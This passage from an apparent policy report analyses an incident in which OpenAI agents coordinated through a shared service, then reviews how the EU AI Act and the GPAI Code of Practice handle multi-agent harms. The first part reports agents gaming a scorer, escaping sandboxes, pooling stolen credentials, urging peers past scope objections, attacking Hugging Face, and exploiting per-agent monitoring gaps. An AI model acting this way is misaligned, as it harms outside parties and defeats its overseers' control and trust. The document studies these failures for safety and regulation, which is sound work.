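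The agents often recognised that they were doing wrong. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some agents refused to take part, so the same models could also respond well. Cotra told Axios that concentrating on more secure test environments is a "losing battle" if future agents are more capable and have the same motives.

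The figure of over 90 per cent is weaker evidence of group influence than it looks, because it describes an unusual set of agents. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the channel were at most 6 per cent of those launched. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation before the investigators published, points out that agents were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already exploring ways to cheat.

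That low share also means an ordinary propensity test could have missed the danger. A thousand clean runs would only limit the rate to about 0.3 per cent, which still allows for 60 such agents among 20,000. A single agent opened the main channel, unaware that another group of agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. A tendency too rare to show up in a thousand tests can be almost certain to appear in a launch of this size, even if no agent influences any other.

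### What contact added

Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved several things that agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, even with far more time. They are somewhat cautious about this because they ran no comparison with lone agents and found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the researchers studied.

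One of their examples does not depend on how skilled the group was. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so only other agents in the group can watch that answer being scored and use what they learn. Agents close to the end of their budgets agreed to submit, or to risk crashing, so that the others could learn from what happened. Some did so under pressure, including one that hesitated until another agent told it that the information would "save hundreds". A test of a single agent could measure its willingness to make such a sacrifice, but not what the others would gain from it.

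Contact with other agents also changed what agents were willing to do. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. A different agent noted that the attack was out of scope and reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents sometimes restrained each other too. When one asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea.

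An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour suggests that most joined for their own reasons. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the labels in detail. The results give some support to the forum commenter who attributed the attack to "just what each individual wanted". But an agent that joined on 11 July could act on what it wanted because others had already found stolen or exposed credentials and posted working methods.

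Part of the group's advantage may have come from having more computing power. OpenAI writes that agents pooled work and computing power from separate tests, which took them "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Anderson cites an experiment by Anthropic in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams also gained little over a lone agent on the same budget. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where agents can combine one another's discoveries and act before defenders respond. Even if pooling explains most of the difference, it requires a group, so testing one agent on one budget cannot show what happens when agents combine a thousand budgets for a common purpose.

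Each agent was already inclined to join a channel when the July test began, and earlier contact between agents had probably helped to produce that inclination. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and thinks that this taught them to look for partners when the tool was switched off. It also trained the research model during months when agents had already improvised a channel. Over one of the training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

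### Changing one condition at a time

If OpenAI had run the same models without the shared service, some agents would still have tried to cheat, as the one in May did. On 9 July, two agents independently gained the same forbidden access to the machines running their tests, so at least some serious steps did not require cooperation. But without the service, agents could not have handed work over to a better-resourced successor, pooled credentials or volunteered to help. An intrusion on the scale of the one at Hugging Face would have been much less likely.

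That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contact, however, because the same service also played a part in the agents' escape from their sandboxes. A fairer experiment would give each agent a private copy of the service with the same weaknesses. Any difference in behavior between agents with private copies and agents sharing the service would then come from their influence on one another. Outsiders cannot run this experiment with the model that mattered most, since OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and the investigators could not query it either.

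The best evidence that work on individual agents could have prevented most of the harm, even with the service still in place, comes from an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident. It measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. If participation in the attack had fallen in the same proportion, about 7 agents would have taken part instead of 700, and possibly fewer, because each agent relied on what others had found. This evidence is preliminary, though, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a figure for how well those instructions work when hundreds of peers are urging an agent on.

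Better behaviour would also have to be widespread, because a minority of agents can do harm even when most refuse. In this incident, the agents that refused to join did not stop the others. OpenAI mentions a few agents that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but the intrusion continued.

A third change would have been to remove the impossible tasks. The channel would probably have attracted far fewer agents, since 93 per cent of the tasks under discussion came from the never-solved set. Developers should still expect some agents to get stuck. OpenAI concedes that in training on this scale it is difficult to make sure that every problem can be solved as intended. It calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, but the first messages in May also came from agents whose tasks depended on files they could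 not get.

Each of these changes would probably have made the incident much smaller, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between the agents and the connection between them. In terms of the corrupted-message example, the shared service provided the contacts, and the agents' readiness to cheat and to follow their peers determined the chance of passing the message on. These agents were not safe, so the incident was not a case of safe agents forming a dangerous group. It also suggests that OpenAI could not have predicted the amount of harm from a score for each agent.

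### A capability score assumes isolation

The incident also undermined the test as a measurement. If evaluators give 100 agents the same task, and one solves it and posts the answer for the other 99 to copy, the recorded success rate is 100 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The statistics for clean runs also depend on the runs being independent. Once agents share answers or encourage one another, a thousand runs may provide little more information than a few.

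Secret help makes each agent look more capable than it is alone, while a properly isolated test can understate what the same agents would do after release, when they can pool their work. A score from isolated agents is a sound basis for decisions about isolated agents, but a developer needs evidence about what connecting them adds before applying that score to connected ones. OpenAI now plans to expand its evaluations of interaction between agents.

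Evaluators also cannot assume that agents are isolated just because they were meant to be. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model use public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Evaluators could check for contact between agents, for example by planting a unique phrase in one agent's environment and searching for it in the other agents' records.

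### Signs that OpenAI saw but did not understand

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were in contact. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

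Heavy use by agents then took the service down on 4 July. The security team treated this as a break-in, closed the weakness it had found and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new channel the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not grasped that the message board existed or why contact between agents mattered. Some of their colleagues had already seen the board. Control should be easiest when all the agents belong to one company, as they did here, yet OpenAI repaired the service without dealing with the group of agents that had damaged it.

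OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This claim is made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about the message board and the attack. Reading one agent's record might have been enough to discover the rest. Anderson notes that, as far as he knows, all current monitoring examines each agent's record separately, and that this approach fails when agents divide a harmful job into harmless-looking parts.

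## Whether the EU AI Act's risk levels reach harms from interaction

The AI Act largely exempts AI systems that a developer is still testing, so its risk levels probably did not cover the agents in the July incident. The risk levels do cover agents on sale in the EU, which can affect one another in similar ways. Lawmakers foresaw some of these effects, and several provisions mention other AI systems, but nearly all of those provisions bind only providers of high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its own intended use.

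### Provisions that mention other systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk duties and amended dozens of its articles, but did not change the wording of the articles in this table.

| Provision | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(13), "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including AI systems | Nobody directly, because it is a definition that other provisions rely on |
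| Article 9, risk management | Foreseeable risks in intended use and under foreseeable misuse | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Article 15(4), robustness | Resilience to errors and faults, in particular those due to interaction with people or other systems; feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Annex IV, technical documentation | How the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems | Providers of high-risk systems |
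| Article 72(2), monitoring after sale | Analysis of the interaction with other AI systems, "where relevant" | Providers of high-risk systems |

As the European Commission notes in its draft classification guidelines, misuse is by definition a use outside the intended purpose. The definition therefore excludes the thousand booking assistants that emptied a town's restaurants, because they were doing what their provider intended.

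Article 9 is a better fit for harms from interaction. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks of using it as intended, and its wording does not limit these to risks that the system creates alone. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Quebec AI institute Mila who also works at Microsoft AI, argues that providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as connections between companies' agents become normal. Nugteren accepts that no provider can test its agent against every possible partner, and proposes that providers instead consider typical situations, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different objectives.

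Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the design of its own system or by supplying adequate technical information. A provider can make its agent more cautious around a rival's agent, but it cannot change how the rival's agent is designed.

Article 15(4) mainly protects a system from its surroundings. A pricing agent that keeps working when competitors' agents send it strange data is robust in this sense, even if it helps to keep prices high. The article's rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after sale, and only to biased outputs that come back as inputs. For example, software might send more police patrols to one district, officers would then record more crime there, and the software would learn to send even more patrols. Two pricing agents with fixed software that follow each other's prices upwards are also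 in a feedback loop, but the rule does not cover it.

Article 72(2) comes closest to requiring someone to study a group of agents. But each provider has to analyse only its own system's interactions, and Nugteren notes that the Act has no mechanism for providers to share what they find. If four companies' agents cause harm together, each company may see only part of it. The Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III. It could use the template to specify what an analysis of interactions should contain.

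One provision outside the high-risk rules also relies on the definition of misuse. The Act bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. This ban can apply to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, which must account for foreseeable misuse. The provider therefore probably has to guard against requests from other companies' agents as well as from people. The ban is narrow, but in it lawmakers imposed a duty about other systems without first classifying the product as high-risk.

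### Classification comes first

Nannini and colleagues identify three factors that determine an agent's legal treatment: the field it works in, the actions it takes outside its own software, and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings is subject only to transparency duties, even if both run on the same model with similar tools. An agent that restarts servers and installs updates may be high-risk if it manages critical infrastructure. None of the three factors concerns how many other agents are present or what they do.

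Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to look for risks from interaction only once its system counts as high-risk, but those risks play little part in deciding whether it does.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly address this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The same applies to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Suppose an employer uses one agent to extract qualifications from CVs, another to score the candidates and a third to book a meeting room for the interviews. The first two would count as a single high-risk system, so their vendor could not avoid the Act's high-risk duties by selling them separately. The third might not be included because, according to the law firm Freshfields, the draft exempts components that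 are genuinely separable and do only procedural or preparatory work.

Nugteren welcomes the rule but points out that it covers only agents that jointly serve one high-risk purpose, not agents under separate control whose combined effect nobody intended. The rule also depends on influence over an individual decision, such as whether to reject an applicant, whereas the empty restaurants resulted from thousands of ordinary bookings.

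### An invented case: 40,000 home batteries

Four companies sell home batteries in the same region, each with an AI agent that buys electricity when it is cheap. Each company has 10,000 customers, and each battery can draw 5 kilowatts (kW). All the agents follow the same public price signal. One afternoon the price drops, and every battery starts charging within seconds. The extra demand is

40,000 × 5 kW = 200,000 kW = 200 megawatts (MW).

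Each company accounts for 50 MW. A large national grid could probably absorb the change, but a small island's grid might not. Suppose these homes are on an island, and part of it loses power even though every agent worked as designed and saved its owner money.

#### Whether any one agent is a safety component

Annex III covers AI systems intended as *safety components* in the supply of electricity. Under the definition the European Union adopted in July 2026, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance, automation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm Cooley describes the change as a way to prevent products from being classed as high-risk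 unnecessarily.

The battery agents exist to lower bills, so they do not qualify by purpose. They probably do not qualify by failure either, because one faulty unit changes demand by only 5 kW, and no unit failed in the invented blackout. A test based on malfunction is poorly suited to the kind of accident Leveson described, in which nothing fails. The answer might change if one company could send a faulty update to all 10,000 of its batteries, because it would then depend on whether the relevant failure is that of one battery or of the software that controls the whole fleet.

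The draft guidelines also require the organisation using the system to be a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Member states give this status to operators of essential services under a separate EU directive. The same software is outside this category when anyone else uses it, including households.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example close to the battery case, an AI system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on a grid. Wrong forecasts can mislead companies that trade electricity, which can affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply. The Commission nevertheless places the system outside the high-risk class because it has no direct link to the potential harm. That reasoning would exclude most harms from interaction, since they occur through other parties'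 reactions.

The draft guidelines' examples are not entirely consistent. They classify software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk in one example, where it supports decisions about critical functions, and exclude it in another, where a human operator checks the anomalies. The final guidelines may distinguish high-risk from excluded software more clearly.

#### Who would have to assess the whole

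The high-risk rules would not require anyone to assess the 200 MW. None of the four companies has a high-risk system, and the Act does not treat the four fleets as a single system with a provider. Electricity law may give the grid operator its own duties.

Classifying all four products as high-risk would help somewhat. Article 9 would then require each company to consider that other batteries respond to the same price. Each could reduce the danger by, for example, making its batteries wait a random time of up to 15 minutes before charging. If all four did so, demand would rise by about 13 MW a minute, giving the grid operator time to react. If only one did, 150 MW would still arrive at once, and that company's customers would start charging an average of seven and a half minutes late. A company could therefore assess the risk correctly and still be unable to remove it. A technical standard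 requiring the same random delay in every product would solve this by coordinating the companies, which separate assessments do not do.

#### If one company runs all the batteries

If one company controlled all 40,000 batteries from a central server, it could see the total demand and stagger the charging, and it would clearly be the provider of the whole system. But the system's purpose would still be to lower bills, so this change would not by itself make it high-risk.

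The argument from failure becomes much stronger, because one error in one system could now move 200 MW. The draft's condition about critical entities still applies, and it is uncertain whether a battery company would meet it. If the company also supplied the system to a designated grid operator to protect the network from physical damage, the system would probably be high-risk because of that purpose.

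| Arrangement | Probable classification under the draft guidelines | Who must assess the 200 MW under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, each lowering bills | Not high-risk | Nobody |
| One company, lowering bills | Uncertain: depends on whether a failure would endanger people and whether the company is a critical entity | The company, if the system is high-risk |
| One company, protecting the grid for a designated operator | High-risk | The company, from 2 December 2027 |

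The batteries draw the same power at the same moment in all three rows. The company's duties depend on who controls the batteries and for what purpose, but neither determines whether there is a blackout.

### Agents that choose their partners

Some agents can find and hire other agents while they work, so perhaps nobody knows the full combination in advance, whereas in the battery case the companies know which product they are selling. For example, an employer might ask a general office assistant to find candidates for a vacancy. The assistant might then search an online marketplace and hire two agents from companies the employer doesn't know, one to summarise CVs and one to score them.

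Recruitment is a high-risk use, so under the draft guidelines the three agents would probably count as one high-risk system. Who its provider would be is much less clear. If the assistant's vendor advertises it for almost any task and does not consistently exclude recruitment, the vendor may already be the provider of a high-risk system. If the vendor does exclude recruitment, Article 25 may transfer the provider's duties to the employer because it put an ordinary assistant to a high-risk use. The employer could then owe a risk assessment and technical documentation for a system that formed seconds after the employer typed a request. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility, which could settle such cases.

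Nannini and colleagues point out that a vendor whose platform supports agents of all kinds cannot predict how customers will use it. They suggest that the vendor either block high-risk uses, by technical means as well as by contract, or design the platform for the strictest class of use it can foresee.

#### What suppliers owe

When Article 25 makes someone else the provider, the original provider has to cooperate. Since the European Union made this duty more specific in July 2026, the original provider must hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company that sells the CV summariser could include such a condition, and the employer would then have to meet the provider's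 duties without the information it needs to do so.

Article 25(4) may be a greater obstacle to hiring agents freely. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies AI systems, tools, services or components used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

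If a hired agent counts as such a supply, the assistant could not lawfully use a stranger's agent for recruitment without an agreement. A marketplace might solve this with a standard contract that every seller accepts. Otherwise, the provider would have to limit the assistant to approved partners. This supports the view that existing rules are enough when authorities apply them strictly, because requiring an agreement would prevent the least controlled combinations in the uses lawmakers consider most dangerous. The requirement would not apply to uses that are not high-risk.

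#### When a change of partners counts as a modification

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to the system after sale that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But an agent can behave differently because its partners have changed, even if its software stays the same. If the new partner is outside the system, its arrival is arguably not a change "to an AI system". If the provider said in the initial assessment that the agent would choose its own partners, the provider foresaw the change. In either case, the deployment topology could change completely without triggering a new assessment.

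Nugteren observes that the Act's definition of "substantial modification" treats modifications as separate events, while agents may adapt continuously after release, through memory or during long tasks. Nannini and colleagues likewise find it hard to distinguish a substantial modification from adaptation that the provider anticipated.

The exemption for systems already on the market, which lasts until their design changes significantly, worsens the problem. According to a recital of the European Union's amending regulation, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit by the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model under the exemption. A company could therefore sell one copy of an agent in November 2027 and a million copies in 2028. The exemption would still apply because the number of copies and the agents they meet are part of the topology, not the design.

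### Incident reports that assume one cause

Reports of actual harm could reveal dangers that classification misses. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system ..." death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

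The definition refers to one system, but the word "indirectly" allows for harm that passes through other systems. The list of harms is more restrictive, and empty restaurants and high petrol prices do not obviously belong on it. Even the battery blackout might not count as disruption of infrastructure if the power came back after an hour, because the disruption must be irreversible.

The Act requires somewhat less proof of causation than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest. A provider must report an incident once a causal link to its system is reasonably likely, even without proof. But the provider still has to suspect its own system, and the suppliers of the petrol stations' algorithms had little reason to do so.

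Fernández Ashman and colleagues were criticizing a draft when they objected that the reporting guidance assumes one system and one event. The European Commission accepted comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by late November 2026. The final version could therefore still include the changes the critics want. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also overstate the guidelines' role by describing them as becoming legally binding. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the binding duty in Article 73.

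That duty formally began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty covers almost no systems yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there were and where they affected the EU. Both companies have separate duties as providers of general-purpose models.

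#### Putting several reports together

Under the original rules, reports about general-purpose models go to the AI Office and reports about high-risk systems go to a national authority. Nugteren warns that every authority may get an incomplete account when an incident involves both, or when each company can describe only what is in its own records.

The 2026 amendments help in some cases. If one corporate group provides both the model and the system, it now generally reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority, but critical infrastructure stays under national supervision. Reporting is also not always as fragmented as Nugteren fears. If the four battery products were high-risk and caused one blackout, all four companies would report to the authority in the country where it happened, which could compare the reports and notice that the batteries had switched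 at the same second. It would have much more trouble noticing a harm that appears in small amounts in twenty countries.

Even with all the records, it can be hard to tell which agent caused a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of cases. AI models have improved greatly since then, and the investigators of the July incident could trace most messages to their source. But those investigators had records from one company, and no provider would have such access for an incident that involves its competitors.

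Outsiders may notice a pattern before suppliers do. A consumer group could see that prices are rising at every petrol station in a city, while each station's supplier sees only its own. Nugteren wants a way for such groups to report incidents, as do Fernández Ashman and colleagues. The Act already lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected infringement, but many harms from interaction involve no infringement.

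### The Commission's guidance on agents

The Commission has started to address agents in guidance on other subjects, but it does not appear to have issued any specifically about them. Its draft transparency guidelines from May 2026 confirm that the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine applies to agents. Nugteren describes the draft as including exchanges of actions as well as content in "interaction". If a provider cannot tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent must identify itself wherever it is likely to do so. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published its transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026.

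Transparency helps a person who is talking to an agent, but it helps less when several hidden agents produce the answer behind one chat window. Nugteren therefore wants providers to disclose that more than one agent contributed. Disclosure would not help the battery owners' neighbours, who never interact with an agent.

The classification guidelines, which contain the rule on combined systems, were still a draft in September 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, and the compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. According to Uuk, members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice on 16 November 2026. Guidance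 specifically on agents may therefore take some time.

### What the Commission can change without new legislation

Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to the high-risk list unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas already in Annex III and pose at least as much risk as uses already on the list. The Commission must weigh factors including how autonomously a system acts, how many people it could harm, and whether there have been reports or documented allegations of harm. A consumer group's evidence could therefore help to change the list even if it revealed no infringement.

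Because critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas, the Commission could use this power to add AI systems that control household batteries connected to a public grid, if it could show that the risk is great enough. Articles 9 and 72 would then require each company to consider how its system interacts with others. The new entry would need careful wording. If it covered only systems that control more than 100 MW, all four companies in the invented case would be exempt at 50 MW each, although their batteries would still draw 200 MW together.

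The power would not extend to restaurant bookings or ordinary retail prices, which are in none of the eight areas. The same limit applies to a proposal Nugteren discusses, to treat a system as high-risk once it is autonomous enough, whatever its field. Nugteren thinks the idea deserves consideration when the Commission uses Article 7, and would combine autonomy with other factors, such as whether an agent acts without a prompt and how sensitive its tools are. The Commission could add an entry like this within the eight areas, but lawmakers would have to amend the Act to apply the threshold in every field.

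Several smaller measures would improve what individual providers do without an amendment to the Act. The Commission could explain in guidelines which interactions a provider should consider under Article 9, and it could ask the European standards bodies for common tests or a standard way for agents to identify themselves. It could also design the incident form so that a provider can name other systems involved. Nugteren recommends trying such measures in pilot projects before making them standard.

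Article 82 also lets an authority require a provider to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. If the four battery products were high-risk, a national authority could use this power after the first blackout to make all four companies add a random delay. Article 82 does not cover the products while they remain outside the high-risk class.

Requiring someone to assess a group of agents with no common provider would take new legislation. The Act places its duties on the providers and deployers of particular systems, and guidelines cannot create a duty for a group that no company provides. Lawmakers would have to decide which groups need an assessment, who must carry it out, and what information each company must share with its competitors. If the agents share a platform, lawmakers could give the task to its operator, but the four battery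 companies share only a price signal.

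## Whether rules for general-purpose models and company frameworks cover groups

The AI Act also places duties on the companies that develop the models inside agents. These duties do not depend on what an agent is for, so in principle they could cover a booking assistant that the high-risk rules leave out. But the duties to assess and reduce risk apply only to models with systemic risk, and concern only harms that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

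### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on a model.

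The condition about capabilities excludes many harms that arise when agents interact. The sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study kept prices high while running on a small open model, so overpricing does not require the most advanced capabilities. Holding three restaurant tables does not require them either. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition much better, because it depended on hacking skills that improve as models do.

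Recitals help courts interpret the Act but create no duties of their own. *Recital 110* includes "the effects of interaction and tool use" among the risks that need attention, without specifying what the model interacts with. Its examples are controlling physical systems and interfering with critical infrastructure, both of which a single agent could do. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves, and events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city, community or field of activity. A blackout caused by 40,000 home batteries might fit the last of these, but deciding when a battery should charge doesn't require a frontier model.

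### What the Code of Practice lists

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Under a related recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market and keep assessing risks throughout its life. The recital does not mention testing several models together.

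The July 2025 Code of Practice fills in the details. Its safety chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Signing is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), mentions interaction in several places in an appendix on identifying risks.

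| Subject | What the appendix lists | How the Code classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | "Colluding" with other AI models or systems | Propensity of the model |
| Miscoordination and conflict | Either of these with other AI models or systems | Propensity of the model |
| Interaction in general | Interactions with other AI models or systems | Affordance or other source of risk |
| Other AI as a tool | Access to tools, including other AI models or systems | Affordance or other source of risk |
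| Chain reactions | Risks that trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Contributing characteristic of a risk |
| Numbers | Number of business users and end-users; scalability, for example through parallelisation | Affordance or other source of risk |
| Copies | Ability to self-replicate | Capability of the model |

The appendix includes all three failures in Hammond and colleagues' classification, which was published five months earlier. But no entry covers how many copies of a model run at once, or which of them can affect one another. The number of users is a poor substitute, since OpenAI's July test had one user and tens of thousands of agents. Parallelisation is more relevant, but the Code mentions it only as an example of what makes a model scalable.

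The Code treats collusion and interaction as possible *sources* of systemic risk, which a provider must consider when it decides what risks its model poses. Only four risks must be on every provider's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A group of agents could contribute to any of them, but harm from interaction is not one of the four.

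### What a provider must do about interaction

Suppose a provider notices that copies of its new model keep prices high when they compete as sellers. Under the Code, it must list risks that might be systemic, considering economic security among other subjects. It must then analyse each risk's nature and sources, including any tendency to collude. Because weaker models do the same, it could reasonably conclude that the risk is not systemic, and it would then have no further duty under the Code to assess it.

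If it concludes that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios, run evaluations, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties". The suggested methods include simulations, so a simulated market would be a suitable test. A test of one seller might also be enough, since the Code never explicitly requires evaluating a group. But the Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, so the standard could rise as multi-agent evaluations improve.

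The case for testing groups is stronger for cyberattacks, a risk every provider has to assess. The Code requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario would, and to match the software and tools that people are expected to use with the model. If criminals could run a hundred copies as a team, an evaluator who tests only one copy has probably underestimated the danger. On this reading, the Code already requires some tests of groups, although its drafters did not say so.

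The provider then compares the results with its own risk tiers. It must define these tiers by the model's capabilities, and may also take account of the model's propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A provider could therefore set a tier for what a hundred cooperating copies can do, but it does not have to. The provider also chooses its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents" as one of eight examples, and mention ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

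The Code handles changes after release better than the high-risk rules do. A provider must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems. If customers began to connect thousands of agents that used to work alone, the provider might have to reassess the model even though the model itself had not changed. Under the high-risk rules, connecting the agents may not count as a modification.

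But the provider has to know about the change. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office explained to the Code's signatories at a July meeting how analysing use after release can support monitoring. A provider that hosts its own model could look for signs that accounts are running large teams of agents, but one whose model anyone can download would see much less of how it is used.

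The Code requires providers to describe the chain of events in a serious incident and analyze its root cause. A provider must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. A provider that only suspects its model was involved must also report if the link is reasonably likely. Each provider reports only on its own model, as under the high-risk rules, but all the reports go to the AI Office.

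### Groups that the model duties miss

#### Models below the threshold

The training threshold of 10^25 operations applies to one model at a time. Suppose a company connects ten specialist agents, each built on a different model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The total is

10 × 3 × 10^24 = 3 × 10^25,

or three times the threshold, yet the Act presumes systemic risk for none of the ten. The Act does not add models together, and it would make little sense to do so mechanically, because ten weak models do not necessarily make a strong one. But Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork of complementary agents could pass through this gap.

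Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what one model can do, because of what Goemans and colleagues call *non-model gains*. These include *inference gains* from extra computing power, *systems gains* from better software or teams of agents, and *asset gains* from restricted resources such as classified data.

Using more compute at inference can improve a model's performance greatly. A Chinese open model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when it used a new method of combining its own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Benchmarks are not dangerous tasks, and these models are now old, but the results suggest that a user can make up for some missing training by using more compute at inference. Running many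 agents is one way to do that.

The threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can designate models below it. *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows a model to count as posing systemic risk because its reach has a significant impact on the EU market. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure this reach. It mentions biases as a risk that becomes relevant when many people use the same model. Designation by reach could therefore help with a million assistants that all run on one modest model, but not with ten moderately popular models that are risky only in combination.

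#### Models from several providers

Suppose a travel company builds a team of agents on models from three providers. One model plans trips, another searches the web and the third makes payments. If all three models have systemic risk, each provider has to consider interactions with other AI when it assesses its own model. But the Code's rule about matching real use covers only uses that the provider is planning or considering, or that it knows about from similar models. The three providers may not know about the travel company, so the rule may not cover its use of their models.

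The travel company does know how the agents are connected, but it has no duties under Article 55 because it did not develop the models. Unless its product is high-risk, the Act does not require anyone to test the three together. The Code allows a provider to cover several of its own models in one report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others, but this option does not divide work among competitors. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) likewise examines which roles within a single provider should be responsible for managing systemic risk.

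#### Designs chosen by deployers

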